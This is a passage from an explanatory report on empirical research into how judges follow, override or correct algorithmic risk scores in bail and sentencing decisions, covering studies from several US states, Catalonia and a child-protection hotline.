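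Angelova and colleagues also compared how often judges released white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. About a third of the judges had a smaller racial disparity than the tool would have had. Judges in the better group tended to be among them, so the study claims that the best judges improve on the tool in fairness as well as accuracy. That link disappears when the researchers use each judge's actual gap instead of the two groups, so it may depend on where they drew the line between better and weaker judges.

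A court might want to let only its best judges override the tool, but the researchers warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to support this. Crystal Yang, one of the three economists, is more hopeful, suggesting in Harvard Law School's *equal opportunity by the numbers* that judges who use algorithms as one important tool may make the best release decisions. The study offers some support for this possibility, but the typical judge in the city already had such a tool and did worse than it did.

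### What the better judges may have known

To find out why some judges did better, the researchers divided them into 19 "high-skill" and 43 "low-skill" judges. They used a loose cut-off, counting a judge as high-skill if the estimated probability of doing worse than the tool was below 90%, so a judge who was 85% likely to do worse still qualified. They estimated that only about six judges in the whole city beat the tool, so most of the 19 probably did not. "High-skill" here means only that a judge had a reasonable chance of beating the tool. The loose cut-off probably makes the differences between the groups look smaller than those between truly good and truly bad judges.

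Better and weaker judges treated recorded facts much alike. They released similar shares of defendants at each risk score, and both released people on probation or parole less often than the score alone would suggest. Across the whole sample, none of the twelve recorded facts showed a statistically clear difference between the groups. One exception, in the appendix, is that when the tool recommended release, each pending charge lowered the chance of release by 3.4 percentage points with a weaker judge and made no clear difference with a better one. Weaker judges may therefore do worse partly because they count a pending charge twice, since the tool's score already includes it.

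The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded facts, much as Kleinberg and colleagues did in New York. Next, they added facts they had coded from the judges' reports: gender, race, homelessness, a missing phone number, an out-of-state address, violence against an adult or a child, aggravating factors and any override pretrial staff had recommended. The table gives each gap from the tool in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

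| | Better group (19 judges) | Weaker group (43 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual gap | −1.54 (0.68) | 3.47 (0.51) |
| Gap of the imitation, recorded facts only | 0.20 (0.56) | 0.72 (0.62) |
| Difference left unexplained | −1.74 (0.66) | 2.75 (0.51) |
| Gap of the imitation, with coded facts added | 0.13 (0.57) | 0.95 (0.59) |
| Difference left unexplained | −1.67 (0.67) | 2.52 (0.50) |

The better judges beat their imitation by 1.74 points, and the weaker judges did 2.75 points worse than theirs. Something outside the recorded facts seems to have helped the better judges and hurt the weaker ones. The study calls this private information, but adding the facts that the researchers could code reduced the better judges' unexplained advantage only from 1.74 points to 1.67, or by about 4%.

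The most important question, why these judges did better, remains unanswered. They may have noticed details in the description of the charges that the researchers did not code, or learned something at the few hearings where somebody spoke up. Luck probably helped too, because the researchers used the same results that appear in the table to put judges in the better group. Nobody observed the useful facts themselves, so the evidence for them is whatever remained unexplained after the researchers accounted for everything they could measure.

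Release conditions are another possible explanation. At the same risk score, the better judges were 9.3 percentage points more likely than the weaker group to order drug or alcohol treatment, 7.2 points more likely to forbid contact with a victim, and 12.8 points more likely to order pretrial supervision. They were 9.9 points less likely to set cash bail. The researchers treat these choices as a sign that the better judges understood defendants' needs, which the tool's scores do not measure.

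But the measure of skill assumes that each defendant either would or would not commit misconduct if released, whatever the conditions. If treatment and supervision reduce misconduct, a judge who orders them could have a low misconduct rate without any special talent for picking whom to release. The public would benefit either way, but the court could then add those conditions to the tool's recommendations so that every judge could use them.

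The researchers suspect that the weaker judges go wrong in setting cash bail, because they must guess how much a defendant can pay and the report has no information about the defendant's finances. A judge who guesses badly may jail a harmless defendant who is poor and release a dangerous one who has money. Among defendants with similar scores who were released on cash bail, misconduct was 4.6 points lower for the better judges than for the weaker ones. Among those released without cash bail, it was 2.9 points lower. The difference between those two gaps could easily be due to chance, so the weaker judges' problem may have little to do with cash bail.

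### How the weaker judges went wrong

The coded facts give some idea of what distracted the weaker judges. An out-of-state address lowered a defendant's chance of release by 9.1 points with the weaker judges and 3.3 points with the better ones. A missing telephone number lowered it by 9.6 and 6.4 points respectively. According to Angelova and colleagues, neither fact does much to predict misconduct.

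The weaker judges gave less weight to some facts that the researchers found more informative. A charge of violence against an adult reduced the chance of release by 4.4 percentage points with the better judges, but by only 2.0 with the weaker ones. Once the analysis allowed for staff recommendations, which strongly affected both groups, weaker judges were also slightly more likely to release people with an aggravating factor than people without one. An aggravating factor is meant as a warning, so this result gives little support to the idea that giving judges more facts will make them more careful.

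These comparisons are suggestive at best. The researchers compared the groups on 21 facts and found three clear differences, when chance alone would be expected to produce about one. The difference for missing telephones fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers also did not publish the results showing which facts predict misconduct, so readers cannot check the claims about over- and underweighting.

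The clearest evidence that judges get distracted comes from how they respond to other defendants' cases. Judges sometimes see a defendant who was arrested for a killing, a rape or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case has almost no bearing on the next defendant. Angelova and colleagues looked at what judges did in the four shifts after their first such case.

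Release rates fell by an average of 5.4 points, with a standard error of 1.7, and were back to normal by the fourth shift. Most of the defendants affected were people the tool had rated safe enough to release. Non-white defendants' chances of release fell by 10.0 points, while white defendants' chances fell by 0.7 points, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. The misconduct rate among released defendants did not clearly change, but the estimate is too rough to rule out a change of a few points.

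A person arrested for shoplifting could therefore have spent the night in jail because of a stranger's crime earlier in the week. The effect faded within four shifts and was much stronger for non-white defendants. This is hard to explain if judges had learned something about risk from the violent case, though most would probably say they had become more careful.

The release rate fell by 5.6 points among the weaker judges and rose by a statistically insignificant 0.2 points among the better ones. This fits the idea that good judges are better at ignoring noise. The difference between the groups again narrowly missed statistical significance, and the evidence that judges in general overreact is stronger than the evidence that only the weaker ones do.

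### What the judges said

The researchers also surveyed the judges. Between May 2021 and January 2022, 28 of the 62 judges rated, from 1 to 5, how important 19 factors were in deciding whether to impose cash bail. Eleven were from the better group and 17 from the weaker one. For each factor, the researchers counted how many judges gave it more weight than was typical.

The groups gave similar answers about recorded facts, such as past convictions, but differed more on facts that the tool leaves out. Seven of the 11 better judges put high weight on mental health, compared with four of the 17 others. For financial resources, the numbers were eight of 11 and six of 17. The second difference makes good sense because these questions were about cash bail, and a judge who does not ask what a defendant can afford has little idea whether a bail of $5,000 means release or jail.

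*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, also mentions that weaker judges seemed to give more weight to demographic factors, including race. The difference on race is two judges in the weaker group versus none in the better group. Most of the judges who answered rated race as a 1 or a 2, so "more weight" could mean a 2 out of 5. The gap on gender was wider, at six of 17 weaker judges and one of 11 better judges.

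Like the reasons on the Harris County forms, these answers may leave out what influences a judge. The survey is more useful as a list of factors to investigate, such as mental health and money, than as an explanation of why some judges did better.

### Other aims and other courts

Judges may have aims that a study does not measure, but this is less of a problem for bail decisions in this city than for sentencing. The law lets the city's bail judges consider only facts relevant to the risk of misconduct, and the court explicitly tells them so.

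The tool did better than 94% of judges at preventing violent arrests, and better than 91% when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. These comparisons matter because a judge who worries mainly about violence could accept more missed hearings and look careless in the main analysis. The result also did not depend on favouring one broad group of defendants. Within every category of race, age, education and charge that the researchers tried, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool.

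These checks would not detect a judge who made exceptions for individuals, such as a single father with a small child. In both groups, about two thirds of the judges said in the survey that whether a defendant was a parent mattered to them. Sympathy for families might explain some of the disagreement between judges and the tool, but it is a poor explanation for why one group did better than the other.

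Public opinion may matter too. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same three economists found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. These judges seem to have been protecting themselves from blame, but a measure based on misconduct would treat their decisions as good or bad predictions.

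The other large uncertainty is how far the results apply outside this city. The city's tool was built and tested on local defendants. A court that imports the PSA may get less accurate scores, which would leave its judges more errors to correct. The city's judges, like those in Utah, also decided mostly from paperwork. A full hearing would give them better facts but also more distractions, and the study cannot show which would affect their decisions more.

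## What changes when judges are given a score

The 62 mid-Atlantic judges always saw a score, so their decisions cannot show what difference it made. In trials in Wisconsin and Utah, judges saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) only in randomly chosen cases.

### One judge in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk numbered each case as it arrived, and court staff calculated the PSA for every defendant. The judge received a printout with the scores, a recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not see which number was coming next, so they could not steer a case into either group. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, believe this was the first randomized trial of algorithmic risk scores in a working court.

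Raji and Liu (2025) report in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that only one judge took part in the trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The interim data cover 1,891 people who had their first hearing in the first year, and the researchers followed each person for 12 months.

This judge could learn much that the PSA leaves out. Every file included a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes told the judge how long the defendant had lived in the area and whether he had a job or family there, usually because a paralegal had asked the defendant beforehand. The prosecutor sometimes also added details. Ellis's lawyer could have brought up the hospital letter at such a hearing.

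*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations, looking only at whether the judge asked for cash bail or a signature bond, the local name for release on recognizance. The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. The 69.9% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the judge asked for cash in about 25% of cases and the tool recommended it in about 36%. At those rates, they would have agreed about 57% of the time even if their choices had been unrelated.

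The printout seems to have changed which defendants got cash bail but not how many. The judge set cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the printout and 25.6% with it. With the printout, the judge's use of cash bail rose from 43% to 52% in cases where the tool recommended it, and fell from 15% to 11% where the tool recommended a signature bond. The scores may not account for all of this change, because the printout also gave the judge a neatly organized criminal history.

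### Did the judge make fewer mistakes?

A judge can make a mistake by giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court, or by requiring cash from someone who would have come to court without it. Researchers can't directly count the people who paid needlessly, because they can't observe whether someone who paid would have come anyway. This is known as the selective labels problem.

Random assignment gets around this problem. Let *p* be the share of defendants who would miss court if everybody got a signature bond. Chance decided which cases had a printout, so *p* should be about the same in both groups. In each group,

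error rate = *M* + (1 − *p* − *A*)

where *M* is the share of all defendants who got a signature bond and missed court, and *A* is the share who got one and attended. The part in brackets is the share who would have attended but had to pay cash. Nobody knows *p*, but it cancels out when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's.

Without the printout, 218 of 943 defendants got a signature bond and missed court, and 487 got one and attended. With the printout, the numbers were 221 and 484 of 948. The error rate was therefore about 0.8 percentage points higher with the printout, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement for missed hearings, new arrests or new violent arrests. But with so few cases, the trial could have missed an improvement of several points.

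The PSA never set anyone's bail by itself, so the researchers had to estimate how it would have performed alone. In 357 cases, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, so they knew how the defendant behaved without cash bail. In 159 cases, the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash, so they didn't know and had to allow for every possible outcome. They concluded that the tool alone would have made more mistakes than the judge about missed hearings and violent arrests, whether or not the judge saw the printout. Its typical mistake was to recommend cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble without it.

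This result doesn't necessarily contradict the study of the 62 judges, in which the tool beat most of them. That study compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, whereas the Dane County tool recommended cash much more often than the judge used it. The tool's scores might rank defendants well even if the county drew the lines on its grid in the wrong places. A more lenient grid based on the same scores might have beaten the judge.

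Counting both mistakes as equally bad also puts a cautious rule at a disadvantage. Fewer than 6% of the defendants were arrested for a violent offence, so a rule that requires cash from more than a third of them will often require it needlessly. Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations could be too severe unless a county considers new crimes and missed hearings serious enough.

The same paper found hints that the printout affected men and women differently. The share of women who got a signature bond rose from 79% to 84%, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. The drop among men seemed to come from stricter decisions about those with high scores. The sample had only 400 women, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. They found little effect on racial differences.

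### Written files in Utah

Several of the same researchers also ran the trial in four Utah counties. Their analysis covers the first arrests of 9,855 people. Judges decided from written files alone, so defendants could not know whether the judge had seen a PSA. The trial left out people with records from other states that Utah's software could not read. If the trial had been in Oregon, a conviction in Washington might have kept Ellis out of it.

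Imai and colleagues report that judges set cash bail when the PSA recommended release in 52.7% of all cases where they were not shown the PSA and 46.1% of all cases where they were. The PSA recommended release in about two thirds of cases. In those cases, judges set cash bail about 80% of the time without seeing the PSA and about 72% of the time after seeing it. The table compares both trials, using percentages calculated from the published counts and shares.

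| | Dane County, no PSA | Dane County, with PSA | Utah, no PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the tool's advice | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Cash bail, all defendants | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |
| Cash bail when the tool advised release | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Cash bail when the tool advised against release | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |

In both places the tool recommended against simple release in roughly 35% of cases. The Wisconsin judge was more lenient than the tool, and the Utah judges were far harsher. Judges' agreement with the tool rose by about six points in each trial, but the amount of cash bail changed considerably only in Utah. A county can't tell whether a tool will reduce the use of cash bail without knowing what its judges already do.

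The Utah judges also responded mainly to advice to release. When the advice was against release, they set cash bail about as often with the PSA as without it. They may have had little room to become stricter, since they were already setting cash bail in 85% of those cases.

With the PSA, judges required cash from about five fewer people in every hundred. This leniency could have led to more crime, but the trial found no clear increase in rearrests. The combined rearrest rate for all the cases in each group was about 16% within two years without the PSA and 17% with it. Cases were assigned to the groups at random, so the comparison is fair, and a gap this small could easily be due to chance. However, the trial can't rule out an increase of one or two percentage points.

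Whether that was an improvement depends on how harmful needless cash bail is. Imai and colleagues tried many values for this harm and for the harm of a new crime. The more harmful they assumed cash bail to be, the more often judges made better decisions with the PSA than without it. A court that sees cash bail as a minor inconvenience might prefer the judges' decisions without the tool.

### The same judge, with and without

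In both trials, the same judges decided some cases with the PSA and others without it. The usual analysis assumes that seeing a score for one defendant doesn't affect how the judge treats the next. Raji and Liu doubt this, because people like to be consistent. A judge who sees a score in only every other case may ignore it to treat everyone alike. Or the judge may notice which factors raise scores and apply them to defendants without scores. Either response would make decisions in the two groups more similar and hide some of the tool's effect.

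Raji and Liu model this as a change in the judge's responsiveness, *J*, which is the chance that the judge follows the tool when the two disagree. In one version,

*J* for the next case = *b* + *f*(share of earlier cases with a score)

where *b* is the judge's starting responsiveness and *f* rises as scores become more common. Suppose a judge ignores scores until they appear in more than 60% of cases, then always follows them. A trial that shows them in half of the cases will find no effect. If the county then adopts the tool for everybody, the judge's decisions will change a great deal.

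The trial could also exaggerate the tool's effect. A judge may respond to a few high-risk warnings but stop responding when there are too many, or lose trust after seeing the tool's mistakes. Using the tool in every case would produce more warnings and more visible mistakes, so judges might respond to it less than they did in the trial. Loss of trust is less likely in bail courts than in hospitals, because judges seldom learn what happens to the people they release, while doctors soon discover a false alarm.

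A trial with many judges could test for these effects by showing some judges the score in a quarter of their cases and others in three quarters. The Dane County trial could not do this because it had only one judge. Raji and Liu use the county's data to simulate how the design might matter, but they do not show that the judge behaved in any of these ways. The small effect in Wisconsin is therefore a good estimate of the effect in that trial, but a less certain estimate of what would happen if every case had a score.

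### Kentucky added a recommendation

Kentucky changed its system for the whole state at once, so its judges did not have to switch back and forth. It also changed the recommendations without changing the scores, which allowed Albright (2025) to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the risk score in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

From March 2011, a court officer interviewed each defendant and added up points from twelve questions. Within 24 hours of booking, the officer phoned a judge, who decided on bail in a few minutes. The judge could learn whether the risk was low (up to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but not the exact score.

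*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the points table for Kentucky's tool. Ellis would have got 7 points for his pending case, 2 for missing court and 2 for his earlier conviction, for a total of 11. The tool also added 2 points for anyone without a verified local address and a year's residence in the area, and 1 for anyone without verified means of support. If nobody could confirm either, Ellis would have had 14 points and moved from moderate to high risk. Kentucky's tool therefore recorded facts that the PSA leaves for somebody to mention in court.

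In June 2011 a new state law recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but only 32% had been avoiding money bail before the law, so judges would have had to be far more lenient to follow the recommendation. To match judges' existing practice, the legislature would have had to set the limit for recommending no money bail at 4 points instead of 14.

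Albright analysed about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail started at 31% and rose by 15 percentage points relative to the change for high-risk defendants. Judges already had the same risk levels before the law, so the tool's predictions alone are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

Some judges may not have been using those levels before the law, however, because mentioning the risk level on the phone was optional until the law made it compulsory. Albright therefore compared defendants just on either side of the limit. After the law, people with 13 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than people with 14. Before it, the gap was already 6.5 percentage points, partly because the judge heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other. The difference between the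 two gaps, 6.2 percentage points, is the most that the recommendation could have added for these borderline cases.

The recommendation was the same on both sides of the boundary between low and moderate risk, so any gap there came from the labels. The gap was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases before the law. Allowing for the other 20% lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only about 16% of people just above the limit avoided money bail, so this is an increase of 30% to 40%.

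Albright also checked defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk points. Judges could learn almost nothing from the label in these cases, since someone with a minor charge and no record is plainly low risk. About 66% of these defendants had avoided money bail before the law, and the share rose by 14 or 15 percentage points after it. This is good evidence that the advice itself mattered. But the study's pre-law period lasted less than three months, which makes all the earlier figures less certain.

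### Cover for a mistake

A judge's mistakes in bail decisions are visible only when the judge was too lenient. McKay describes a man in Fayette County, Kentucky, who could not pay bail of $7,500 in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can prove whether he would have come to court if released, but if the judge had released him and he had committed a serious crime, everybody would have known who made that decision.

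Albright argues that the recommendation gave judges some protection from that blame. In a simple version of the argument, the judge sets money bail if

chance of misconduct × cost of a visible mistake > chance of detention × cost of detention

where the costs are those the judge feels. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the defendant will get into trouble if released, and a 50% chance that money bail will keep him in jail. If a visible mistake costs the judge 3 units and detention costs 1, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.5, so the judge sets money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release, and some of the blame for a mistake would fall on the legislature. If the cost to the judge drops from 3 to 2, the left side becomes 0.4 and the defendant goes home. The judge's estimate of the risk has not changed.

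The Kentucky results fit this account, but they also fit others. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's wishes, and others because they disliked having to give a reason on every call. Albright's data cannot separate these motives from the fear of blame. The motive matters to a court designing a tool, because a requirement to explain might work even where judges have little to fear from voters.

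The explanation would also fit Utah, where judges became more lenient when the tool recommended release but did not become stricter when it recommended against release. It fits the Wisconsin judge less well, since that judge seems to have become more lenient in some cases and stricter in others.

### From decisions to releases

Even after the change, most of the judges' decisions did not match the law's recommendation. The law recommended against money bail for every low- and moderate-risk defendant, but only about 46% avoided it (31% plus the 15-point increase).

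The effect on release was even smaller. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for this group rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 37 points. The rate was already 63% because many people who had to pay bail managed to pay it. Not requiring bail saved them money but did not change whether they were released. Differences in samples and dates may also explain some of the gap between the two studies.

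The early increase in releases did not last either. More than half of it had disappeared by 2016, according to Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, which notes that judges often overrode the tool but also that the law changed to give them more freedom to do so. Albright's figures end in 2013, so they cannot show how much of the decline came from judges losing interest.

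Judges did not extend the new leniency equally. According to Albright's slides on the Kentucky research, judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a Kentucky Law Journal article, describes the same pattern among people at moderate risk. Criminal Legal News adds that judges treated moderate-risk white defendants as if they were low risk. These accounts may all rest on the same research, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

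Albright's earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that judges in counties with a larger share of white residents responded more to the law. Black defendants could therefore have gained less even if every judge had treated Black and white defendants alike. But the paper also found a racial difference within individual judges' decisions about people at moderate risk, though unrecorded facts could explain some of it. Still, the law, which was meant to reduce the use of money bail, seems to have helped white defendants more.

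### Young offenders in Virginia

Virginia gave judges risk scores to help them decide which people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies to keep out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* found that judges then gave longer sentences than before to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But the study found no solid evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

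The result was disappointing partly because of how judges treated age. Like the PSA, Virginia's formula counted youth as a sign of risk, but judges often gave young offenders a lighter sentence than the score suggested. Age was one of the most informative factors in the scores, so judges' reluctance to sentence young people more harshly limited the scores' usefulness, and greater accuracy would not have changed that.

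Leniency for young people is easier to defend than the longer sentences that Black offenders received. As in Kentucky, some of the racial difference might reflect facts missing from the data. But the results from both states, which used different tools for different decisions, suggest that judges may depart from scores in ways that favour white defendants.

The decline in judges' use of the score has no single explanation. New judges may have arrived with less training, or existing judges may have decided that they learned little from the score. The attention that comes with a new programme also wears off. Most trials last a year or two, so their results could easily overstate a tool's effect over ten years.

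### Judges' own accounts

Some judges hardly use the scores. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a sentencing tool the state had recently introduced. Most of the judges ignored it, and some called it useless or a waste of time.

Pruss found that judges ignored the tool for more practical reasons than a dislike of algorithms. After years of public opposition, the state's sentencing commission had changed the tool so much that it mostly suggested when a judge might want more information. Some counties already routinely prepared a full report on the offender, so the suggestion added nothing. Some judges had also received less information about the tool than others. Judges who ignored it were therefore not necessarily rejecting good advice.

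Sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed judges about bail hearings and found that they chose when to rely on a score. According to techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), which reproduces a news account of the study, some judges said the score saved time in hearings that often last less than five minutes. Judges also considered their reputations. They often deferred to the score when a charge seemed to come from poverty or addiction and not to threaten public safety, because a mistake in such a case would do their reputation little harm.

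Judges told Esthappan that they were more sceptical of the score for charges such as rape or domestic violence. One reason was that a person with no criminal record can still be dangerous to a partner, which a tool based mostly on criminal history may miss. This is a sensible use of the facts of the case. Another reason was that a bad outcome would be much worse for the judge as well as for the victim. Someone reading the file could not tell which reason led to the decision, and the judge might not be sure either.

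DeMichele and colleagues offer what they call the intuitive-override model, in which the judge reacts quickly to the facts and then sometimes stops to reconsider. The judge overrides her own first reaction, not the tool. A score could help by giving her a reason to pause. If Ellis's judge starts to set bail because of his missed hearing, a low score for new arrests might prompt a second look. The same score would do nothing if she glanced at it only after making up her mind.

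This model is plausible, but interviews are weak evidence for it because judges' accounts of their own reasoning can be unreliable. Researchers could test it by asking judges to write down a decision before they see the score and another afterwards.

### Too much trust or too little?

Judges, as a group, do not appear to simply follow the tools' recommendations. Even when judges had the PSA, their decisions matched its recommendations in about three quarters of cases in Dane County and fewer than half in Utah. In Kentucky, over half of low- and moderate-risk defendants still faced money bail after the law.

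Most of these judges used the advice selectively. The weight they gave it depended on the charge, the defendant's age, the risk of blame and, it seems, the defendant's race. Judges didn't disregard the advice completely, except perhaps in Pennsylvania. Agreement rose in both trials, and Kentucky's recommendation changed thousands of decisions.

Departing from the tool's advice could make decisions better or worse. A court keeps a judge in the loop so that someone can treat Ellis's hospital letter differently from a weak excuse. But if the judge follows the tool for people with sympathetic faces and overrides it for everyone else, the result could be less fair than either the tool or the judge alone. The studies are much better at measuring how often judges depart from the advice than at explaining why, and in Kentucky the official reason might be just "flight risk".

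Selective use could also hide overreliance on the score in particular cases. A judge might override the score for every serious charge and accept it without thought for every minor one. The judge would look independent on average, but a person arrested for shoplifting would get no real review. If the database listed somebody else's conviction under that person's name, the judge would not catch it. Agreement rates can't reveal this, because an accepted score counts the same whether or not the judge checked the record.

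### The pooled evidence

A review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Postconviction Placements, and Release* (2019), combined 22 studies of what happened when courts and other agencies adopted risk assessment tools. The studies covered young people and adults, and decisions both before trial and after conviction. Overall, adoption was associated with small reductions in detention, other restrictive placements, and reoffending.

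Those results disappeared when the reviewers removed the studies with a high risk of bias. There was also too little research to say whether the tools widened or narrowed racial gaps. The review came out before the stronger studies from Dane County and Utah, but their findings, a null result from one judge and a modest fall in cash bail in four counties, would not have made the overall picture much clearer.

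Many studies in this field compare a court before and after it adopts a tool, but courts rarely change only one thing at a time. Kentucky's 2011 law, which ran to about 150 pages, added the bail recommendation and also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. Albright removed those offences from the data. A researcher who counted people in jail before and after the law might have credited the algorithm with keeping out people whom the police had never arrested. Comparing release rates might instead have understated the algorithm's effect, because the people most likely to be released were no longer coming before a judge.

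## Letting judges correct, add and explain

When a Kentucky judge rejected the tool's advice with the words "flight risk", nobody could tell whether the judge had spotted a wrong entry, learned something new about the defendant or simply disliked the recommendation. To tell these apart, a court needs a longer procedure. The court shows the judge and both sides every input, recalculates the score after a correction, and provides a place to enter facts the tool lacks. The judge may then depart from the recommendation, recording the reason. Later, someone reviews the records and decides whether facts that come up often should become inputs.

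Courts, probation offices, prisons and child-welfare agencies already take some of these steps, though none of the examples below includes all of them. Most of the research concerns officers and caseworkers, who, unlike judges, answer to a supervisor.

### Showing every input

In the mid-Atlantic city with the 62 bail judges, the report lists every fact that went into the scores. Angelova and colleagues say that the judges learned the points system in training. The two scores of 1 to 6 are based on totals of up to 73 points for missing court and 30 for a new arrest. A judge can work out these totals to see how close a defendant came to the next score.

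Printing the inputs helps only if someone who knows the truth has time to read them. That is usually the defendant, or a lawyer who has just spoken to him. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia. The report in Virginia circulates at the arraignment, but judges and prosecutors can see it in advance, so the defence has the least time to find a mistake. Sending everybody the report at the same time would take little effort, though nobody has measured how many errors it would reveal.

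Prisons in Catalonia, Spain, use a tool called RisCanvi to advise on parole and temporary leave. Staff interview inmates and fill in up to 43 items. *Automating (In)Justice*, an audit by the advocacy group Eticas, found that inmates knew too little about their classification, and had too little legal support, to challenge it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that an appeal would be very difficult in any case, because judges regard the prison administration as the real decision-maker. Besides a list of inputs, inmates need someone who is obliged to answer their objections.

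### When the score is wrong

The best evidence on whether people notice bad scores comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records with public agencies. The county later discovered that some database searches had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had been seeing some incorrect scores.

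*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores that staff should have seen. The data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated around 30% when the score was right or too high, and almost 60% when it was too low. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low were then accepted for services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

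Staff were less good at catching scores that were too high. The tool marked the most serious reports as mandatory investigations, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. They investigated 57% of the reports marked by mistake. That is rightly lower than the 66% for all marked reports, but well above the 45% of reports they investigated overall. Further down the scale, whether a score was too high made little visible difference to how often staff disagreed with it.

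The data don't show that staff recognised the errors, because a worker who listened to the caller and read the family's history without looking at the score would produce much the same pattern. At least some staff must have used the tool, since investigations followed its scores more closely after the launch. Staff probably weighed the score against other information, which reduced the effect of a fault they may not have known about.

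Staff had that other information because they could still look up the facts in the county's database. They had also made these decisions for years without a score, and people hired later may not have the same habit of checking. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the tool displayed no inputs. If it had, staff might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the database. A court that prints the inputs could see either result, so it should also give the judge and lawyers a quick way to check the underlying record.

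Judges may catch different errors from staff in Allegheny County, who were better at catching those that made a case look too safe. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations with clerical mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow those that were too lenient for violent offences.

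### Recalculating after a correction

Suppose Ellis's lawyer shows that the prosecutor has dropped the open shoplifting case. Under the Public Safety Assessment's points table, his total for missing court falls from four points to three, which is still a 4 on the scale. His total for a new arrest falls from seven to four, which lowers that score from 5 to 3. A judge adjusting by eye might instead lower both scores a little. The recommended level of supervision may change too. Since the tool's rules forbid scoring by hand, somebody in the courtroom needs access to the software.

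If staff can change an input, they can also change the result. One pretrial officer told Riley that when a defendant was on the edge between two recommendations, he would go back and alter the answers on employment and drug history to see what happened, and he sometimes kept the change if he thought it was legitimate. Even honest officers can disagree about the correct answer. Virginia's tool counts a defendant as employed if he works at least 20 hours a week. One staff member applied that rule, but an officer in the same agency said the minimum was 30 hours and that odd jobs didn't count.

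A court could guard against this by recording the old value, the new value, who changed it and the document that justified the change. It could also limit corrections to inputs it can verify with a document, such as whether a charge was dismissed. Both proposals are sensible, but no study described here has tested them.

An entry that was right when staff made it can also be wrong by the time somebody relies on it. RisCanvi assessments are valid for six months. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violence between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, either because they had never had one or because it had expired. In California, San Luis Obispo County Probation Department's *Probation Department Policy/Procedure Manual* lists events that let an officer reassess someone before the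 usual twelve months, such as repeated violations that lead to two or more court sanctions. A bail court could treat a dismissed charge the same way and recalculate the score without waiting for a lawyer to ask.

### A place for other facts

Ellis did miss his hearing, so the hospital letter doesn't correct the record and needs its own field. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers note aggravating factors in about 10% of cases, mostly because they think the defendant might harm someone in the community. A form with space only for aggravating factors has no place for the letter. Virginia's form also has space for mitigating facts.

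Free text has its own problems. Riley heard about a place with no formal override policy, where the head of pretrial services had built a good relationship with the judges, partly by bringing cake to their meetings. Her supervisors wrote a narrative for each file, but Riley's source thought these narratives had no basis in science or best practice. Kentucky calculates its scores centrally to keep them uniform, but its officers also write reports on matters such as a defendant's finances and past conduct. Those reports give officers plenty of room to steer a judge away from the recommendation.

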